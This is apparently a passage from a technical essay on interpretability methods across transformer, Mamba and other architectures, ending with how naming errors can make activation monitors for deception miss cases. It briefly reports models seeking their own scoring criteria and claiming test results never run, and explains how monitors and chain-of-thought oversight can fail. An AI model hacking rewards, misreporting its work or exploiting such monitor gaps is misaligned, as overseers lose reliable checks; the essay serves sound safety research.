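| the same, plus unlabeled prompts of the kind the tool reads | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| grade-school math problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| control: a random direction sent through the map for ordinary questions | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

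The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the best imported probes were just as good. The first three rows use the same hook points and tools and differ only in the data used to fit the map. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without the candidate answers that the correctness direction scores.

The control row is essential because without it, a failed transfer can look successful. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed in which a direction transferred between model families often changed the target model's behavior, but random directions changed it about as much.

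Transfer can also fail within one model family. *Gemma 2 2B* and *9B* share a design, yet *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that the 2B model's accuracy on a Bulgarian–English steering task was 1% with steering from the 9B model, compared with 31% with its own. Steering transferred better for languages common in web text. This fits the finding that a map works only where its training data covers what the tool reads, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

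Success with a probe doesn't guarantee success with steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the direction that worked best as a probe was not the one that steered best. A researcher who moves both methods to a new model has to test each.

All 11 of Armstrong's models have a standard residual stream. The results don't show whether a linear map could connect a transformer to Mamba, or to a model with four streams.

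### Lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Researchers have tried lenses and steering on recurrent models since at least 2024, when Paulo and colleagues applied the tuned lens (a logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer) and contrastive steering vectors to Mamba. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that such adaptations have had "varying success".

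*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a clear result for the logit lens. In transformers, the lens recovered nothing in the first 70–80% of the layers, then improved sharply in the last quarter. Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B had the same pattern. Both also had a drop at the final layer that fits a mismatch in normalization. (Normalizing the final vector twice would cause such a mismatch.)

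This reproduces a known finding on two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, so it supports using the logit lens on them. It doesn't yet support steering them, because the experiments didn't include steering in either model. In Gemma 2 2B, the lens predicted where steering would work. At layer 22, where the lens recovers some answers, a steering vector made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". At layer 13, where the lens recovers none, steering had no effect.

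The link between steering and the logit lens isn't reliable even in transformers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks on six models and reports that steering can succeed where the logit lens doesn't decode the answer.

### Steering by multiplication

Mohan and colleagues did steer recurrent models. Across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, their intervention improved performance by 8.27% on average. But they use "steering" for a different operation. Ordinary steering adds a vector $v$, while their method multiplies selected entries by a factor $s$:

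$$x \to x + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_k \to s\,x_k$$

Multiplication leaves a zero entry at zero, but addition can change it, so the result isn't evidence that steering vectors work in state-space models.

For Mamba-130M, they chose layer 20 because their analysis suggested that information passes through a bottleneck there. They found 668 "subspaces" in that layer with activations that varied strongly across inputs, and removed each one to see how much the model's predictions suffered. They then multiplied 435 of them by 5 and another 155 by 2. (There are 768 "subspaces" in total, the same as the width of the model, so each seems to be a single entry of a vector. Most researchers would not expect that from the word.)

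Their controls support the choice of what to steer more than the claim that steering improves performance. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, steering the chosen part of layer 20 gave 72.5%, against 67% for random subspaces and 59–69% for neighboring layers, but the model also scored 72.5% without steering. Elsewhere, Mohan and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.5%, on the same benchmark. The difference may be because the control experiment measured next-token accuracy.

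### Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a transformer. They ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and applied a sparse autoencoder to each residual stream. For every Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap,

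$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

where $M$ and $P$ are the sets of tokens that activate the two features. Of the 12,288 Mamba features, 12,285 (99.98%) had a match above 0.35, which Nagaraj and colleagues call "aligned". They conclude that methods developed for transformers will likely transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity". An earlier comparison of the two families by Wang and colleagues, which used correlations between activations, had also found broad alignment.

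"Aligned" is a strong word for these scores. If two features each fire on 100 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share about 52 of those tokens. The best match in the study scored 0.41, or about 58 shared tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cutoff after seeing the range of scores, and did not measure how high unrelated features would score.

The two dictionaries also differed in size. Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features, so each Mamba feature had 32,768 chances to find a match. If an unrelated feature has a probability $p$ of passing the cutoff and there are $N$ independent candidates, the probability of at least one false match is

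$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this is 71% for a dictionary of 12,288 features and 96% for one of 32,768. The true value of $p$ is unknown, so the example shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

The 99.98% figure also takes no account of unmatched Pythia features, because the search ran only from Mamba to Pythia. Even if every Mamba feature had a different partner, at least 20,480 Pythia features (62.5%) would have none. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the larger dictionary may inflate the match. A stronger test would use dictionaries of equal size, search in both directions and score random pairs for comparison.

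The layers didn't quite correspond either. The team describes both activations as coming from the midpoint of the model, but `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` comes after 13 of Mamba's 24 blocks (54%), and `blocks.3.hook_resid_post` comes after 4 of Pythia's 6 (67%).

Mohan and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Mamba and transformers. They report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and say that just 5% of features transfer between the architectures. The appendix with these figures doesn't define the measures, so they can't be compared directly with the 99.98%. Both results could be right, because two features can fire on similar tokens and still have different effects on the output.

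A crosscoder avoids the need to match two dictionaries because it is a single autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction in each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) used one to compare a five-layer mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary (dense) transformer. The crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the method overestimates what the models share.

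Two facts weaken that inference. Separately trained models have no common axes, so they can represent the same concept with unrelated directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports that standard crosscoders almost never produce a feature exclusive to one model, because of their shared training objective.

A setting from earlier work also performed poorly in the new comparison. One version of the method designates some features as shared and gives them a smaller sparsity penalty, which earlier researchers set at 0.1–0.2 times the normal one. Chaudhari and colleagues got poor reconstructions at that ratio and needed about 0.7. They suggest this is because the earlier work compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, while their two models were trained separately. Their revised crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense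 model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

### What patching one part at a time can miss

Feature matching shows what activates a feature. To find out what a part of a model does, researchers usually patch it, most often one part at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains what this can miss.

Suppose that part A outputs a single number, $a$, which feeds into part B, and that B outputs a single number, $b$. Both numbers are 0 on the original prompt, and B normally copies $a$. The table compares two rules that could produce the model's output from $a$ and $b$.

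| Patch | $a$ | $b$ | Output if $y = a + b$ | Output if $y = a + b + a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, so B copies it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B together | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Patching A and B together distinguishes the rules, but patching either one alone does not, because the extra term then vanishes. Patching A alone keeps $b - a$ at zero, and patching B alone keeps $a$ at zero.

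In a real model, B never follows A so exactly. Kadu and colleagues analyzed 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention outputs. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the rules they considered, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection between the two parts had a mean square over ten times as large under joint patching as under single patches.

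This doesn't mean that 171 runs contained an interaction. It means that if there had been one, single patches would have given much weaker evidence of it. To test for an interaction directly, a researcher can force both outputs and calculate

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

where $Y(u,v)$ is the result with A forced to $u$ and B forced to $v$, and 0 stands for a part's original output. If the two effects simply add, $T$ is zero. In the example, the rule with the extra term gives $T = 6 - 0 - 3 + 0 = 3$.

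Kadu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Small's name-mover heads and the earlier heads that stop them from attending to the repeated name. In the median run, a name mover's effect shifted by 2.62% of its usual size when an earlier head changed, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. Reusing a single-patch result was therefore fairly safe on average. But the experiment forced the name mover's output, so it couldn't test whether the earlier head changes what the name mover writes.

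The interactions that single patches can miss also depend on how the parts are connected. For idealized cases, Kadu and colleagues prove that with a linear connection, single patches can miss a simple product of two effects, as in the table. With normalization, patches can miss only much more complex interactions, and with a softmax or a gate, they miss none of the kind studied. The same patching experiment can therefore reveal more in one architecture than in another, even if the parts have the same names.

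Barez and colleagues point out that in mixture-of-experts models, a patch can change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect combines the effects of the patched activation and the change in routing. Repeating the patch with the original routing held fixed would help separate the two.

### Similar effects from different parts

Even a large, well-controlled effect may not identify a unique part. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studies heads in Mamba-2 that write strongly to the recurrent state at boundary tokens, such as the one at the start of a text. It compares two ways of selecting these heads. Set A contains heads that respond to the start token but not to other boundary tokens, and set B contains the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets have only 13 of 254 heads in common.

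They then removed each set's outputs and compared the rise in prediction error with the rise from removing random sets of the same size. The errors are in nats, and each extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

| Heads removed | Extra error just after the start token | Extra error when predicting a newline |
|---|---|---|
| set A | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| set B | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| set A without the 13 common heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
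| set B without the 13 common heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Set B has effects at least as large as set A's, though the two sets share few heads. A researcher who had tested only set A could easily have called it *the* mechanism for handling boundary tokens. The shared heads explain much of B's effect just after the start token, but they can't explain A's effect on newlines.

The same problem arises between architectures. Jiang and Zhang also removed attention heads that attend strongly to the start token in Pythia-1.4B, which increased the error by 2.22 nats. Removing the corresponding channels in a Mamba-1 model increased it by 2.13 nats. These nearly equal effects don't make the heads and channels the same kind of part, because the heads spread a fixed total of attention over tokens, while the channels control how strongly a token writes to a state.

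Similar activity can mislead too. One group of Mamba-2 heads responded very similarly to start tokens and newlines (cosine similarity 0.89–0.90). But random groups of heads from the same depths scored 0.82–0.86, and removing the selected group didn't reproduce set A's effects.

Intervention names also need checking. In Jiang and Zhang's experiments, `delta_zero` sets the whole step size to zero in Mamba-1. In Mamba-2, it removes only the part that depends on the input, and a learned bias keeps the step size above zero. The intervention raised the error just after the start token by 1.71 nats in the largest Mamba-1 model and by 0.03 nats in the largest Mamba-2 model. Part of that gap may come from the difference between the two operations, so the results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

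### Which test supports which claim

| Test passed | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| same outputs as the original | the tool runs the model correctly | a name may refer to the wrong activation |
| expected shapes and equations | the activation fits the definition in the ways tested | a lens or probe may not work on it |
| predicted interventions, with controls | changing the activation has this effect on the tested inputs | other parts may have the same effect, or the effect may depend on them |
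| known finding reproduced | the method works for this kind of question on this model | other methods and other questions remain untested |

Calling two parts equivalent requires stating in what sense. If it means that both fit the same definition, checking every condition in the definition is enough. For example, a query head in GPT-2 and one in LLaMA are both attention heads, whatever they have learned to do.

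If a shared term means that parts of two models do the same job, similar single-patch effects are only a reason to look further. A researcher should also compare joint patches, include controls and check whether other parts produce the same effects. The patches must cover the same range in both models. When Kadu and colleagues let single patches cover a wider range than joint ones, joint patching appeared to be worse at detecting some interaction in 105 of 185 runs. After they matched the ranges, the number fell to 9. Even if the parts match on all these tests, the results support equivalence only for the prompts, patches and outputs tested.

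## How mismatched terms can mislead safety analysis

Some AI developers now check a model's activations before release for signs of deception and other behavior that its text might not reveal. If the check reads the wrong activation, or only part of what the model carries forward, the developer may miss these signs and conclude that the model is safe.

The wrong safety conclusions in this section are invented examples, but several of the errors behind them are documented. We say which parts are real in each case.

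### How developers use internal evidence

The April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes large-scale monitoring of activations. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and identified features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation awareness (recognizing a test). During the later stages of training, the team repeatedly did the following:

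1. Sample transcripts and record the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
2. Flag a transcript if that value is in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
3. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and drop groups with an uninteresting cause, such as fiction about the concept.
4. Review the most concerning groups by hand.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

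Anthropic also includes internal evidence in its summary of the main findings for Claude Mythos 5. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that, according to interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses internal evidence to check whether the alignment assessment is reliable. This evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. In one chat, an early version of the model reported test results for a game strategy, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations included "never actually ran it in the session".

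The table shows how precisely the two cards locate these readings.

| Reading | Location given | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| autoencoder features, Mythos Preview | a middle layer, about two thirds of the way through | the layer number and which vector in the block |
| steering, Mythos Preview | the residual stream at every token, sometimes at several layers | which layers |
| written descriptions, Mythos 5.1 | the activation at a given token | the layer and the vector |

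Outsiders can't compare these results with readings from another model without the missing details, which Anthropic's own staff can look up. Without knowing which layers were used, outsiders also can't tell how strong an intervention was, because in a standard residual stream, adding the same vector at three layers puts three times that vector into the final sum. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic read the wrong activations.

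Both sets of analyses used early versions of the models. Anthropic warns that the behaviors shown for Mythos Preview may not fully represent the final version.

### A monitor that reads the wrong vector

Suppose a monitor for deception applies a linear probe to $x_{\text{mid}}$, the residual stream between the two sublayers of a block. To keep the arithmetic short, the vectors have only two entries. In a deceptive transcript, the block receives $x_{\text{pre}} = (3, 1)$ and its attention output is $a = (-1, 0.5)$, so

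$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + a = (2, 1.5)$$

The probe direction is $w = (1, 0)$, and the monitor flags any score above 1.5. The correct activation scores 2, so the monitor flags the transcript. If the monitor reads the attention output instead, the score is −1 and the transcript passes.

The transcript is invented, but the substitution is realistic, since TransformerLens' documentation gave one new name to both vectors. The resulting error in the score is

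$$w \cdot x_{\text{mid}} - w \cdot a = w \cdot x_{\text{pre}}$$

which is everything that earlier blocks had written along the probe's direction.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help, as a second, harmless transcript shows:

| Transcript | $x_{\text{pre}}$ | $a$ | Score on $x_{\text{mid}}$ | Score on $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive | (3, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | 2 | −1 |
| harmless | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

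On the wrong vector, the harmless transcript scores higher. Any threshold low enough to catch the deceptive one flags both.

A percentile threshold can hide the mistake, because a monitor set to the 99th percentile of the wrong scores still flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, as intended. Reviewers might notice that the flagged transcripts have little to do with deception, but they would not see the deceptive ones the monitor missed.

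Reading $x_{\text{pre}}$ by mistake is harder to notice because the deceptive transcript then scores 3, so the monitor gives the right answer. The monitor fails only when the attention sublayer changes the verdict, for example by raising a score from 1 to 2.

### Reading only part of what the model carries

A probe can read exactly the vector its author intended and still miss information stored elsewhere in the model. For instance, a probe on the mean of four residual streams can miss a concept that two of the streams encode with opposite signs, because they cancel in the mean.

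It is unclear how often this matters in trained models. In the model that Peng and colleagues studied, the streams had different effects but overlapped enough that much of their content may exist in more than one stream. However, the experiments measured average effects on predictions, and a rare property such as deception could be confined to one stream without changing those averages much.

A probe can also miss information held in a recurrent state. In an invented example, a text hints at a harmful plan over ten tokens, and each token writes 0.5 along the probe's direction into a state with almost no decay. Each write is below the threshold of 1.5, but together they add up to about 5. A probe on the residual stream finds nothing until a later token reads out that total. A softmax head couldn't build up this total because its weights sum to at most one, so combining ten values of 0.5 gives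 at most 0.5.

A developer who reports that a property is absent should therefore show that the unread parts don't matter. Researchers at Google DeepMind did something close to this for DiffusionGemma, a language model that writes many tokens at once and refines them over up to 48 steps. Between steps, the model passes on its current draft and an extra vector for each token position. This vector averages token embeddings, weighted by the model's predictions, so it can represent several candidate words where the draft shows only one.

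In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) restricted each vector to the eight most probable tokens and, in a separate test, to tokens with a probability above 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed at their normal level in both cases. These tasks therefore didn't require the discarded information, though it could still matter for something else. Many of the eight tokens were also hard to interpret. Late in the process, one token often has nearly all the probability, so the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

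### Comparing "the same" layer or head

Suppose a team measures evaluation awareness two thirds of the way through an ordinary transformer, then at the same relative depth in the looped model Huginn, and finds less of it in Huginn. In Huginn, that depth, counted in sets of weights, falls inside the loop, so the model reaches it 32 times. A low reading on an early pass might only mean that the model hasn't yet done the relevant computation.

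The term "head" can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a team finds that removing two heads reduces deception by 20% in GPT-2 Small and by 60% in Llama-3.1-8B. If the team removed key-value heads in Llama, each of which serves four query heads, it compared removing two query heads with removing eight.

### Why counting layers doesn't measure hidden reasoning

Layer counts can also affect how much people or other models learn from monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer. A standard transformer's layer count limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it must write a token. The more it can do between tokens, the less of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

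*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this limit, called opaque serial depth. It breaks a model's computation into simple operations, each on at most two numbers, and takes the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a readable state, such as a token of text. If several circuits of reasonable size compute the same function, the measure uses the one whose longest chain is shortest. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, so published values are upper bounds.

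Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Layer | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden layer | multiply, apply the nonlinear function | 2 |
| second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers in pairs (two rounds), apply the nonlinear function | 4 |
| output | multiply, add four numbers in pairs (two rounds) | 3 |

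The total is 9. Even in this network, the three layers contribute different amounts.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms appear because adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 blocks, a width of 1,152 and 32,768 tokens, the rule gives $26 \times 76 = 1{,}976$. Their detailed count gives 1,954.

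Counting blocks therefore works well enough for similar transformers, and the two measures correlate strongly across open models. It fails for the designs that matter most to this question:

| Design | Why the layer count misleads |
|---|---|
| looped transformer | running the whole model $k$ times per token multiplies the depth by $k$, with no new weights |
| COCONUT, which feeds its final hidden state back in as input instead of writing a token | 1,000 such steps multiply the depth by 1,000, with the same layers |
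| Kimi K3 | its delta-rule layers are deeper than ordinary attention layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | repeated normalization of the stream-mixing weights adds $100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200$ operations |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Each of those normalizations works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't add much hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They still consider Kimi K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, but less than the same depth from stacked layers.

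The word "recurrent" is also too broad. For a general recurrent network, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Mamba avoids this because its recurrence also has a parallel form. For example, a program can multiply eight decay factors in pairs, which takes three rounds instead of seven consecutive steps. Sheffield's team therefore puts Mamba's depth only moderately above that of a comparable transformer, even when a program runs Mamba token by token.

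### Depth figures need definitions too

Replacing layer counts with opaque serial depth doesn't remove the naming problem. Gemma 3 1B has at least three published depths at the same text length:

- 5,728, from Brown-Cohen's automatic calculator
- 4,490, from the same team's calculation by hand
- 1,954, from Sheffield's team, whose definition allows more work in each operation

A developer could make a new model look shallower than Gemma just by comparing figures from different methods.

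The choice of readable states matters far more. DiffusionGemma has the same base transformer as Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose depth is at most 21,235. If the states between refinement steps don't count as readable, Engels and colleagues get a bound of 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, or 28.6 times as much. If they do count, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.)

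Engels's team argues for the lower figure on the basis of its experiments with the extra vectors. Sheffield's team classifies the same model as having high depth. Their rule treats a state as readable only if:

- the model first learned to produce human-understandable content there, such as text or code
- nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning
- nobody has changed the model to interpret the outputs as another kind of data

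DiffusionGemma's extra vectors fail this test, whatever later experiments find in them.

The disagreement is about when to decide. Developers can use Sheffield's rule to settle the question before training, while they can still choose another architecture, but the rule ignores much of what happens later. For example, a model whose chain of thought turns into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as having low depth. Experiments like those on DiffusionGemma reveal more about one trained model, but Engels and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for models trained differently. A safety report could reasonably give both figures.

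OpenAI's public statement about its model Astra also needs careful reading. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of its frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The quote doesn't define depth, and GPT-4 isn't the model Astra replaced. Sheffield's team points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as they were.

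### Keeping an old threshold

A threshold that works in one program can fail in another that runs the same model. In the probe example, if TransformerLens centers the residual stream, as its documentation describes, $(2, 1.5)$ becomes $(0.25, -0.25)$ and the score falls from 2 to 0.25. This is below the threshold of 1.5, so the monitor fails to flag the deceptive transcript, which we invented for this example.

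Smaller shifts can distort a trend. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a team sets its threshold at the 99th percentile, which is 2.33. The monitor flags about 100 of 10,000 transcripts. If a software change then lowers every score by 0.5, the monitor flags about 24. The team might report that concerning behavior has dropped by three quarters, although the model hasn't changed.

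Recomputing the threshold in the new program would fix the problem in both examples, but not one caused by a change like that in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, after which a monitor using `output[0]` could read only the first transcript in each batch.

Even a tiny numerical difference between two programs can change the verdict for a transcript close to the threshold.

### Would testing each model be enough?

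Developers could arguably avoid most of these errors without a shared vocabulary. A team that tests its monitor on labeled transcripts from the model it wants to assess doesn't need to know what other people call the activation. If the monitor reads $a$ instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$, its accuracy will usually be poor and the team will look for the cause. Behavioral tests can also help decide what a term should cover. Engels and colleagues adapted existing tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. This result supports their lower depth figure for DiffusionGemma.

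Such tests should come first, since a correctly named probe that doesn't work is useless. But they leave some gaps:

| Error | Documented part | Would labeled tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| reading $a$ instead of $x_{\text{mid}}$ | one documented name for both | usually |
| reading a neighboring block | conflicting ways to count layers | often not, because neighboring vectors are similar |
| reading one stream or no recurrent state | streams differ in their effects | only if the tests include information carried elsewhere |
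| comparing unlike layers or heads | one word for different units | no, because each probe can work in its own model |
| keeping a threshold after an update | centered weights; the Hugging Face change | only if the team repeats the tests |

Labels are another limitation, because a team can label staged examples of deception but can't be sure that real cases look the same inside the model. Developers want internal evidence partly because a model might behave well while hiding something. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The survey also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability.

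Intervening on a model doesn't always settle what a reading means. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that strongly amplifying a feature linked to a forbidden action often suppressed the action, sometimes because the model refused. A researcher who expected the behavior to increase can't tell from this result alone whether the feature works this way or the hook is wrong.

Testing on each model would catch the crudest errors. Precise definitions matter most when people claim that something is absent, compare models, or reuse results after the software has changed.

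### What a safety report should state

A report should describe each internal reading in enough detail that another team with access to the model could repeat it. The table gives an example for an invented hybrid model with 60 blocks.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| model version | the released version, not an earlier snapshot |
| software | library and version number, raw weights, 16-bit numbers |
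| activation | $x_{\text{mid}}$ in block 40, counting from zero |
| tokens | every token the model wrote; the highest score counts |
| not read | the recurrent states in 45 of the blocks |
| threshold | 1.5, the 99th percentile of 10,000 ordinary transcripts, recomputed after the last software update |
| test on this model | flags 92 of 100 staged deceptive transcripts and 1 of 100 harmless ones |
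| control | a random direction, with its own 99th-percentile threshold, flags 3 of the 100 deceptive transcripts |
| result | 500 transcripts from normal use, with no case of deception among those flagged |

These numbers support a much narrower claim than "the model is not deceptive". If deception in normal use resembles the staged examples, the monitor catches 92% of it, so finding no case in 500 randomly chosen transcripts puts the true rate below about 0.65%, with 95% confidence. The row on recurrent states shows where an exception could be.

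The report should also specify which pass it refers to if the model is looped, and which stream if the model has several. A figure for opaque serial depth needs to come with the definition and method used, the text length, and a list of the states that count as readable.

Developers may not want to publish their architectures. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both measured the same way. For a probe, a developer could publish the test results and the kinds of state the probe didn't read, and give the exact block number only to outside evaluators.
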